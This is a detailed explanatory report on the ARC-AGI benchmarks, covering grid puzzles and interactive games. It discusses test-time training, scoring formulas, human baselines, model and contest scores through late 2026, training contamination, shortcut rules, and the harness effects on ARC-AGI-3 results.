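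Akyürek and colleagues also tried the procedure beyond grids, on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly language-based reasoning tasks. They used ten examples of each task and did no earlier training on similar tasks. Average accuracy rose from 50.5% with the examples in the prompt to 57.8% with test-time training. Nine tasks improved by at least five percentage points, including matching brackets and putting adjectives in the right order. But accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on evaluating logical expressions, which requires working through several steps.

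### Why assistants rarely retrain for one user

The procedure needs examples with known answers, and most people who ask an assistant for help don't have any. Someone who wants a letter to a landlord can explain the problem but can't supply three similar letters known to be good. Language also has no operation like rotating a grid that would turn a few examples into hundreds while keeping the answers correct.

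Even with suitable examples, retraining takes a lot of computation. Each practice item needs one pass forward through the network and another backward to work out how the weights should change. With 250 items about as long as the original prompt, a single round of training takes at least 500 times as much computation as reading the prompt once, and the user would have to wait for it before getting an answer. Separate weights for each user also have to be stored, and they make it harder for a company to process many users' requests together.

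Retraining can also make the model worse, as happened with logical expressions. When Zhao and colleagues let some of CHARM's shared weights change as it learned new puzzles, its accuracy on those puzzles rose by less than one percentage point, while its accuracy on the old ones fell from 80.0% to 78.3%. A company that changed an assistant's weights for each user would need a way to check every version, including whether it still refused dangerous requests.

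Putting the examples in the model's context avoids most of these problems, and on grid puzzles it no longer leads to a lower score. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, well above any self-retraining system in this section.

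## What do scores on puzzles with worked examples show?

GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, which measures how many test grids a solver reproduces exactly. Each task has at least two worked examples, typically three, and one or more test inputs. The solver gets two attempts at each test input, and an attempt counts only if every cell is correct. A solver that gets one of a task's two test inputs right earns half the credit for that task, and the final score is the average over all tasks.

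### Public and hidden puzzles

Both tests divide their tasks into sets according to who can see them:

| Set | Tasks in ARC-AGI-1 | Tasks in ARC-AGI-2 | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 | Everyone |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Everyone |
| Semi-private | 100 | 120 | ARC Prize, and AI companies' servers during tests |
| Private | 100 | 120 | ARC Prize only |

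When ARC Prize tests a company's model, the semi-private tasks pass through that company's servers, so they could leak. The private tasks are safer because contest entries run without internet access. Each entry attempts both hidden sets in one run. Teams see their semi-private score during the contest, but ARC Prize calculates the private scores only after the contest closes.

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that ARC-AGI-1 needed a successor partly because it was vulnerable to brute-force search. The organisers had also used the same 100 private tasks in four contests and given teams about 10,000 scores on them. One score reveals almost nothing about a task, but a team that keeps every change that raises its score gradually fits its system to those 100 tasks. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, most ARC-AGI-1 tasks also take only one or two reasoning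 steps.

ARC-AGI-2 puzzles combine more rules than those in ARC-AGI-1. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each into the hole that has its shape. In another, the position of each object depends on where the previous one went, so the solver has to place them in order. Some rules depend on context, such as one that stacks shapes on the left or the right according to the colour of their outline. Other puzzles use shapes as symbols, so that a rectangle with two holes, for example, may show which colour to paint every shape with two holes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that AI systems given this puzzle tried ideas such as symmetry and mirroring but didn't work out that the rectangles were symbols.

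### What "100% solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize tested candidate ARC-AGI-2 tasks on 407 members of the public between November 2024 and May 2025. They worked alone at computers in 90-minute sessions and earned $115 to $150, plus $5 for each task they solved. A task could enter the hidden sets or the public evaluation set only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. The claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 means that every task in those sets met this rule, not that any one person solved them all.

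The rule can let in tasks that most people fail. If ten people try a task and each has a 30% chance of solving it, the chance that at least two succeed is 85%:

```
1 - 0.7^10 - 10 × 0.3 × 0.7^9  =  1 - 0.028 - 0.121  =  0.85
```

People solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% if each task counts equally. Chollet and colleagues treated any view longer than five seconds as an attempt, so someone who skipped a task after ten seconds counted as failing it. This probably didn't lower the figures much, because the median attempt lasted 2.3 minutes, slightly longer than the median successful one.

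GPT-6.2 therefore does much better than an average person. It scores a little below the whole group's 100%, but that 100% was guaranteed because ARC Prize removed the tasks the group failed.

ARC-AGI-1 has a similar gap between its human baselines. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private tasks. But the average person scored 64% on the public evaluation tasks, which are easier, according to research cited in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025).

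It is less clear how much harder ARC-AGI-2 is for people. *ARC-AGI-3* gives average times of 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task. Chollet and colleagues measured an average of 2.7 minutes on ARC-AGI-2, which would make the increase about fivefold instead of tenfold.

### Commercial models

The table shows how selected commercial models have scored since 2020. From the o3 preview onwards, all the scores are for semi-private tasks.

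| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – | – |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, less computing | 75.7% | – | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, more computing | 87.5% | – | $4,560 |
| May 2025 | o3 as released, medium effort | 53.0% | 3.0% | – |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | – | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's refinement loop | – | 54% | $31 |
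| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | – |

The 2026 scores come from a dated list by ARC Prize that doesn't include costs. However, ARC Prize treats cost as part of the result because it considers efficiency part of intelligence, and its *Leaderboard* plots cost against score.

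The o3 preview produced the first large jump in scores. Its score rose by 11.8 percentage points when it generated 1,024 samples per task, using 57 million tokens, rather than six samples, using about 335,000. The costs in the table are ARC Prize's estimates, based on the price of a later model, o3-pro. Chollet and colleagues estimate $200 and $20,000 per task for the two settings, so the amounts are uncertain, but even the lowest is well above the roughly $5 per task that ARC Prize paid people.

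The jump did not carry over to harder puzzles in the same format. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025, and at medium effort it scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize considers scores below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 too low to mean much. Even with the extra computing, the preview had failed to solve about 9% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, although ARC Prize considered them straightforward for people.

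By late 2026, neither test could separate the best models. On ARC-AGI-2, each task is worth about 0.8 percentage points, so GPT-6.2's lead over GPT-6 amounts to one task. On ARC-AGI-1, ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored 98.5%, one and a half tasks short of the maximum. If they all fail on the same grids, those grids may be ambiguous or contain a mistake, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

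Weaker models still differ widely on these tests. Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 74.0% on ARC-AGI-1 in October 2026 but 23.5% on ARC-AGI-2. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 22.7% on the first and 1.9% on the second.

### Offline contests

Contest entries have to run on limited hardware without contacting a company's model. These are the highest scores on the private tasks:

| Contest | Test | Highest score | Next highest |
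|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Icecuber, 20% | – |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | MindsAI, 55.5% | The ARChitects, 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC, 24.03% | The ARChitects, 16.53% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Fields Model, 91.25% | Tufa Labs, above 85% |

Progress between the first two rows was slow. The best score before the 2024 contest was 33%, according to ARC Prize. MindsAI had the highest score in that contest but did not publish its code, so the ARChitects won the prize. In 2025, MindsAI came third with 12.64%.

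ARC Prize released the 2026 results on 4 December. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85%, the target set in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model won the Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Chen's top score would have won even if it had been below the target, because 2026 was the contest's last year with ARC-AGI-2 and, under the rules, the prize would go to the top score regardless.

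The rise from 24% to 91% happened under the same hardware and time limits, which allowed 12 minutes of one graphics processor's time per task. ARC Prize (2025) put the cost of NVARC's winning entry at $0.20 a task, and Chen's probably cost about the same. ARC Prize estimated that the higher-compute version of the o3 preview cost more than 20,000 times as much, and it got a lower score on easier puzzles.

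### Had the models practised for the test?

While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed that the model's reasoning named colours, in the phrases "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid". ARC Prize had given the model only grids of numbers and had not mentioned ARC-AGI or colours. In the official puzzles, 3 is green and 6 is magenta, so the model had recognised the format and knew its colour code.

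In their report on the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues take this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. They couldn't tell whether Google had included it on purpose, or how much it helped. The code appears wherever people discuss the public puzzles, so knowing it doesn't show that the model had seen any hidden task. The Decoder goes further and says that AI labs now tune their systems to ARC's specific logic. OpenAI did train on ARC puzzles. It told ARC Prize that the o3 preview had trained on 75% of the public training set. ARC Prize had not yet tested a version without that training when it published the preview's scores, so the effect of the training was unknown.

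Training can inflate a model's score in two ways. The training data may include the hidden tasks themselves, or it may include so many similar puzzles that the hidden ones require little adaptation.

The offline contest is strong evidence that leaked tasks can't explain the whole rise. An entry without internet access scored 91.25% on tasks that ARC Prize had never sent to an AI company. Unlike in earlier contests, teams got no feedback on the private tasks while improving their systems. A leak could still have raised the semi-private scores of commercial models, but those scores are only a few points higher than Chen's private score.

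Practice on similar puzzles is harder to rule out. Suppose all puzzles followed two-step rules made from the 20 operations in the earlier example. There would be only 400 rules, and a developer could generate thousands of puzzles for each. A network trained on them could solve a hidden puzzle by recognising which of the 400 rules it followed, without having to combine operations in a way it had never practised. With five steps there would be 3.2 million rules, too many to practise thoroughly, so the network would probably have to learn something more general. Raventós and colleagues saw a similar shift from recognising tasks to solving new ones when they increased the variety of training tasks. A high score on hidden puzzles doesn't show whether a network recognised rules it had practised or worked out new ones.

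ARC Prize matched the difficulty of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation and hidden sets so that people's average accuracy differed by at most one percentage point. It wanted a score on one set to predict the score on another, but the more alike the sets are, the more it helps to practise on the public puzzles. Chollet and colleagues conclude that even a test with hidden tasks can be overfitted if those tasks resemble the public ones too closely, and they think this was happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

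Reviewers compared the tasks and removed overlaps where one program would probably solve two of them. A solver should therefore rarely be able to reuse a complete rule from a public task, though it can reuse parts of one. Nguyen and Trinh found with NVARC that generated puzzles don't always help either.

Experience with one ARC-AGI test was also not enough to do well on the next. The ARChitects' 2024 system, built for ARC-AGI-1, scored 56.0% on that test's semi-private tasks but 2.5% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2 has puzzles that combine several rules, depend on context and define their own symbols, so whatever the best models of 2026 learned from practice had to cover such puzzles.

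The rise in scores is therefore good evidence that AI systems can now work out a new combination of familiar ideas from a few examples, at least in a format they know well. It is much weaker evidence that they learn efficiently in Chollet's sense, because nobody has measured how much relevant practice they had. The missing experiment is to train two otherwise identical models, one without any ARC puzzles or imitations, and compare their scores.

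### Right answers from unintended rules

ARC-AGI scores depend only on the final grid, so a solver gets full credit for a correct answer even if its rule isn't the one the puzzle's author had in mind. The toy puzzle shows how this can happen when a model reads colours as numbers. "Mirror, then add 1 to the smallest number above 0" fits both examples and gives the correct answer for the new input. But the numbers are arbitrary labels. If the colours labelled 1, 2 and 3 were labelled 5, 8 and 4 instead, the intended rule would recolour 5 as 8, while the add-1 rule would turn 4 into 5.

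Beger and colleagues tested how often models rely on such shortcuts. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easy puzzles in the ARC format, with 30 puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Three models from 2025 attempted each puzzle once with the grids as numbers and once with the grids as images. They had to state the rule as well as produce the answer grid. The researchers judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

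One puzzle requires removing the top and bottom objects, and a human participant stated exactly that rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. Its rule fitted the examples but produced the wrong answer. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 got it right by listing the least frequent numbers in order and choosing the second smallest.

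These are the results when the models could run Python code. People saw only images.

| Solver | Correct grids from text | Correct text answers with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids from images | Intended rule stated from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| People | – | – | 73.0% | – |

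People gave an unintended or wrong rule with 7% of their correct answers. When the puzzles were presented as text, o3 got slightly more grids right than people did, but it gave the intended rule less often. Models' rules also tended to refer to cells, rows and numbers, while people's rules more often referred to objects and shapes.

The size of this gap is uncertain. The researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. If all of those were unintended or wrong, the human figure would rise from 7% to 26%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true figure could be well above 7%. People might also use numerical shortcuts if they had to work from numbers, which the researchers didn't test. They reply that they are criticizing the common inference from a high score on text puzzles to humanlike abstraction. Their results support that criticism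 even if people would also take shortcuts with numbers.

The researchers checked whether models had followed their stated rules by comparing the rules with the answer grids, and the two matched in more than 90% of the cases they examined. This makes the rules reasonable evidence, though a model could still produce an answer first and then find a rule that matches it. When the researchers repeated 48 puzzles three times, a model's rule got the same classification all three times in only about 55% of cases, although the overall proportions were stable.

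When the puzzles were shown as images, the scores instead understated the models' ability to find the rules. All three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. They often misjudged the grid's size, and o3's score rose from 5.6% to 29.2% when it could use code, probably because image-processing software helped it read the picture. Much of the difficulty was therefore in reading the grid and drawing the answer rather than in finding the rule.

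The three models are much weaker than those of late 2026, so the percentages may no longer apply. In later research on the question, *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) studies conceptual understanding in reasoning models. It cites *PotARCin*, a newer paper by Beger, Yi and Mitchell on evaluating how systems acquire skills in abstract reasoning tasks.

A rule that fits the examples by accident will often fail on the test input, so GPT-6.2's high scores limit how often its rules can be badly wrong. It could still be using shortcuts that happen to work on the official puzzles. Beger and colleagues also ran preliminary experiments on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and found signs that models had overfitted to the numbers that usually represent colours. Researchers could repeat this check on current models by replacing those numbers with a new set of arbitrary symbols for each puzzle. A solver that has found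 the intended rule should do equally well with any set of symbols.

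## What do scores on games without instructions show?

In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver has all the evidence from the start, in the worked examples. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to gather evidence by acting, and also work out the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* lists the four abilities ARC Prize designed the test to measure: exploring, modelling how the game works, choosing a goal, and planning how to reach it.

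The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 possible colours. Each game uses some of the same seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. A new player of the game code-named cd82 doesn't know that one key turns a bucket, that another uses the bucket to apply paint, or that the goal is to copy the target picture in the top left of the screen.

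Each game has several levels, and the player must complete each one to reach the next. The first is an easy tutorial. Later levels add new mechanics and combine them with earlier ones, so a player who has misunderstood the tutorial will probably get stuck. The designers relied only on core knowledge and left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also kept the games' descriptive names secret, since a name could give away the aim.

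The designers treated two games as too similar if one program could play both and was no more than half as long as separate programs for the two games put together. They also tested levels with random moves, which were supposed to complete a level at most once in 10,000 tries. Tutorials can be easier. Random play completes the first level of a game called ls20 once in 355 tries.

The finished test has 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private games. ARC Prize wanted practice on public tasks to help less than it did in ARC-AGI-2, so it made the hidden games harder than the public ones and different from them. Consistent with this, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% in ARC Prize's official test with the same harness, according to the company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

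High scores on the public games are weak evidence of adaptation. By the end of July 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed several systems with scores of 99% or more on the public games, while no model had passed 31% on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize has also released software that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people made.

### How the score works

The score is called relative human action efficiency (RHAE). It compares the number of actions an AI takes on each level with a human baseline. Only moves in the game count, so an AI can reason or run code for as long as it likes between moves. For a game with five levels, leaving out two caps explained below, the formula is:

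```
Level score:   S = (h / a)²      (0 if the AI doesn't finish the level)
Game score:    E = (1×S1 + 2×S2 + 3×S3 + 4×S4 + 5×S5) / 15
Total score:   T = average of E over all the games
```

Here h is the human baseline for the level and a is the number of actions the AI took. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level, and an AI takes 10, 12, 20 and 50 actions on the first four levels and fails the last:

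| Level | AI's actions | Level score | Weight | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.69 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.04 | 4 | 0.16 |
| 5 | Not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 3.30, and 3.30 / 15 is about 22%. The AI completed four levels out of five, but squaring the ratio takes away most of the credit for slow ones. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns a quarter of the credit, and the last level alone is worth a third of the game. (ARC Prize's design rules ask for at least six levels per game, although its scoring formula assumes five.)

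An AI can earn a capped bonus for beating the baseline on a level. The text of ARC Prize's paper gives the maximum level score as 115%, but the formula caps the ratio h/a at 1.15 before squaring it, which allows 132%. A second cap keeps the whole game's score from exceeding the weighted share of levels completed, so the discrepancy matters only when an AI is faster than the baseline on some levels and slower on others. At the launch in March 2026, The Decoder reported a maximum level score of 1.0, and ARC Prize added the bonus later.

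To limit costs, ARC Prize also stops a model that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The AI in the example only just finished level 4 in time. ARC Prize considers the effect on scores negligible, because a level finished after the limit would earn less than 4%. But a stopped model also loses its chance at the later levels. If it would have finished level 2 after 60 actions, it loses levels 3 to 5, which carry 80% of the weight. The limit could therefore matter more than ARC Prize suggests for a model that learns slowly.

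### Can people really solve 100% of the games?

ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. It reports 486 participants in its paper and 458 in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Participants received no instructions and had up to 30 minutes for each game, although staff asked them to finish after 20. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

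Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize accepted a game only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they played. Many games had six or more such players. As with ARC-AGI-2, the 100% claim is based on this rule, which allows a game even if eight of the ten people failed it.

The claim also doesn't mean that people typically score 100%. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people completed it. People who gave up before finishing a level don't affect its baseline.

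OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48%. This can be compatible with the 100% claim. Suppose ten people try a game with five levels. Two complete all of them at the baseline pace and score 100%. The other eight complete three levels at the same pace and then get stuck, which earns 6/15, or 40%. The game passes ARC Prize's rule, but the average score is 52%.

OpenAI published its estimate of the human score while arguing that ARC Prize's test conditions had made OpenAI's model look weak, so it had an interest in a modest estimate. But the estimate may be too high for the hidden games, because OpenAI gave it alongside scores on the public games, which are easier, and because ARC Prize had removed sessions in which people rushed through games with little effort.

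The online critic momom2 called the contrast between 100% for people and below 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", or choosing an analysis because it gives the desired result. The objection to the human figure is fair, because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed, but it doesn't explain the low AI scores. Since ARC Prize stops a model at five times the baseline, any level that a model completes earns at least 4%. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, so it can have completed at most about an eighth of the levels, counted by weight. A more lenient formula would still have shown that it failed to finish most levels.

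### How the first models failed

The other three models that ARC Prize tested for the launch scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. Two slightly later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of these two models playing the public games. Its staff wrote down a correct strategy for each game, used coding agents to compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

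Most often, the models identified what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus had identified by its fourth step that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another applied paint. It never combined these into a plan to turn the bucket the right way and then apply paint to match the target picture, and it scored 0%.

The models also mistook new games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. But ls20 depends on key combinations, so the model used its actions to test ideas that could not work. People also use what they know to guess how a new game works, but the models erred by taking a slight visual resemblance as evidence for a whole set of rules.

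Even completing a level did not always help with the next one. In a game called ka59, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough to complete anyway. The second level required the player to match shapes and push objects, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. If the score measured only whether a model completes the first level, Opus's result would have looked like learning.

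The two models differed in how they handled competing explanations. In a game based on mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but kept returning to other explanations, such as Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Opus identified the mirror effect almost immediately and completed the first level. In other games, Opus was more likely than GPT-5.5 to settle on a false rule and act on it confidently. This comparison is less certain than the examples because GPT-5.5's reasoning was not visible in the normal test. ARC Prize ran it separately in a mode that encouraged it to describe its interpretations, which may have led it to list more of them.

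The test conditions may also have caused some of the confusion. OpenAI found that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. If earlier models lost their reasoning in the same way, this could explain why they failed to build on a discovery. It explains ka59 less well, because there Opus carried a wrong theory from one level to the next.

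### From below 1% to 100%

Scores rose slowly at first. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% around the beginning of June, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*. Around then, ARC Prize rewrote its instructions to tell models more clearly that they could carry notes from one move to the next. Much larger increases followed in July and September.

Since September, ARC Prize has reported results with two harnesses, which it defines in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. These are selected results for the semi-private games:

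| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 70.3% | 100% |

The Standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal. ARC Prize lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7% without naming the harness, but the score is well above the model's Standard result, so it must come from the Provider Adapter.

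The change of harness explains only part of the rise. With the Standard harness alone, the best score went from 0.5% to 81.2% in about eight months. Which model leads also depends on the harness. GPT-6.2 scores highest with the Provider Adapter, but Fable 5.2 is about 11 percentage points ahead of it with the Standard harness. The claim in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates" the test at 99.9% holds only with the Provider Adapter.

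Astra's two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the 62.7% is for the maximum setting and the 99.9% is for a lower one, called high:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
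| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference, and 99.9% was the best of six similar results. With the Standard harness, more reasoning usually helped a lot, but Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model with hidden reasoning turned off writes its reasoning in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

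Practice may account for some of the rise, as it may for the grid puzzles. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten. Opus 5 also scored far higher than Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3, but on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private test of interactive puzzle games, the two models' scores were too close to show which was better. This suggests that part of Opus 5's gain was specific to ARC Prize's games, though one other test is weak evidence.

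Memorised solutions are a less likely explanation for Astra's score. The games always respond to the same moves in the same way, so a model that had learned the solutions to the semi-private games could repeat them without remembering its earlier reasoning, and should do well with either harness. But Astra scored 36 points lower with the Standard harness at the same reasoning setting, which fits a model that was working the games out as it played.

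### Good at puzzles, bad at games

A model can score high on grid puzzles and low on the games. In ARC Prize's list, Inkling 2 Small, a model by Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on the games in ARC-AGI-3. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the puzzles and 5.81% on the games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored only slightly higher than these two on the puzzles, at 83.9%, but reached 72.44% on the games. The list does not include the harness, so some of that difference may come from the test conditions.

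The July results don't have this problem, because ARC Prize had not yet introduced the Provider Adapter. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% and Opus 5 scored 88.3% with the reasoning setting that ARC Prize also used for the games. Yet Opus 5 scored almost four times as high as GPT-5.6 on the games.

The games require something that the puzzles don't, but we can't tell what from the scores alone. It may be exploration. In the toy puzzle, Example 2 ruled out rotation, and the solver only had to look at it. A game player has to think of an action that would rule out a wrong idea, and then take it. The games also last much longer, so a model can fail because it loses track of what it has learned. OpenAI's experiment supports this second explanation. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's reasoning and summarised old moves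 instead of deleting them.

### Fewer actions than people

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to need more actions than people even after it could complete the games. The official score understates Astra's lead because it gives little extra credit for beating the baseline, and none once a game's score reaches 100%.

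ARC Prize observed that the best models tend to either understand a game or not. When they do, they generally play about as efficiently as people. Methods that try large numbers of actions still need far more moves.

The baseline represents a typical person among those who completed the level, so about half of them matched or beat it. But many testers did not finish some levels. If OpenAI's estimate of 48% is roughly right, Astra did much better than the average member of the public who came to the test centre.

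However, people and models had different reasons to save actions. Participants earned $5 for each game they completed in a 90-minute session, so it made sense to try a key and see what happened, even if a minute's thought would have made the move unnecessary. A model can reason at length before every move without lowering its score. OpenAI notes that models don't know how ARC Prize will score them, but models also don't have to hurry to finish games before a session ends. A fairer comparison would give people as much time as they wanted and pay them more for using fewer actions.

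The result is still strong evidence that a machine can learn how an unfamiliar game works from few interactions. But as with the grid puzzles, nobody has measured how much relevant practice Astra had in training.

### The offline contest

ARC Prize also ran an offline contest on ARC-AGI-3's private games in 2026. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56% and Fields Model came second. Nobody won the $700,000 Grand Prize.

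Scores were much lower in a preview contest in the summer of 2025, which Tufa Labs also won, with 12.58% on three hidden games. Its system, StochasticGoose, used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, then tried those actions, looking for a winning combination. The second-place system kept a map of the screens it had seen and scored 6.71%. Three games are too few for a precise comparison with 2026, but the methods also changed.

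According to ARC Prize, the top three entries as of 30 June 2026 all used language models small enough to run on the contest's hardware. Tufa Labs was first with a 27-billion-parameter model that played by writing and running code, while the other two used a model that looked at pictures of the screen and chose actions directly. Tufa Labs found that its hand-made tools made the model play worse. The developer of the third-placed entry warned that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results, as one would expect if the hidden games differ from the public ones.

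Frieder's system of notes and scripts, described earlier, scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. It ran on one graphics processor for nine hours. This score is not directly comparable with Tufa Labs' final score, because the final ranking uses the private games.

The contest is good evidence that the abilities behind the commercial scores don't depend on a company's secret model or very large amounts of computing. It is weaker evidence that a system could adapt without help, because the teams built their entries for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize keeps such systems off its official leaderboard because it wants to measure how well a model plays games that nobody specially prepared it for.

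### What the games leave out

ARC Prize says the environments are deterministic and closed-ended, with a tightly bounded format, and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result. If the player presses a switch and a door stays shut, one press is enough to show that the switch doesn't open it in that situation. If a working switch opened the door only 70% of the time, a single failure would prove very little, and the switch would still fail three times in a row 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Learning from few trials is much harder when results vary like this, and ARC-AGI-3 does not test it.

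The games are also small. The screen shows only 4,096 cells, nothing happens while the player is thinking, and people can complete most games within a few minutes. The semi-private set has only 55 games, so each is worth about 1.8 percentage points. With the Provider Adapter, the best models now score so close to the maximum that the test can hardly distinguish them. GPT-6.2 scored 100%, GPT-6 scored 99.95%, and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.09%.

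Finally, every level has a definite end. Players start without knowing the goal, but moving to the next level confirms that they have reached it. The number of levels is limited, and the designers have made sure that each can be solved. A scientist choosing a research question or a manager trying to improve a school gets no such confirmation, and may find that the goal itself needs to change.

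## How much of the gain on games comes from writing programs?

A system can do better at the ARC-AGI-3 games because it has a stronger model, remembers more of what it has seen and thought, writes and runs code during the game, or uses a better harness designed by a person. Systems that write programs usually change several of these at once, so a high score doesn't show how much the programs contributed. Better-controlled experiments suggest that running code helped the models of mid-2026 a great deal, especially when they also had a complete record of the game. The strongest models now get close to the maximum score without running code.

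Nearly all of these experiments use the 25 public games, which may be in newer models' training data, so comparisons between two setups of the same model are more informative than the scores themselves.

### A model of the game, written as code

An executable world model is a program that predicts what each action will do. The agent writes it while playing:

```
repeat until the game ends:
    write or revise a program that predicts the next screen
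    replay every past action in the program
    if a prediction differs from what happened:
        revise the program again
    search inside the program for a useful series of actions
    for each action in the series:
        predict the next screen, then take the action
        record what happened
        if the prediction was wrong, drop the remaining actions
```

Replaying and searching use no moves in the real game, so they don't lower the score. If the agent doesn't yet know the goal, it can plan an experiment instead.

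*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such revision in the game ls20. The agent's program predicted that a key would stay orange, but the key turned blue. In a replay, the program accounted for 138 of the 139 recorded moves. After the agent added a rule for the colour change, the program accounted for all 139, and a search through 795 simulated states found a way to finish the level. As with the grid puzzles, a program that accounts for every recorded move can still be wrong about situations that have not come up yet.

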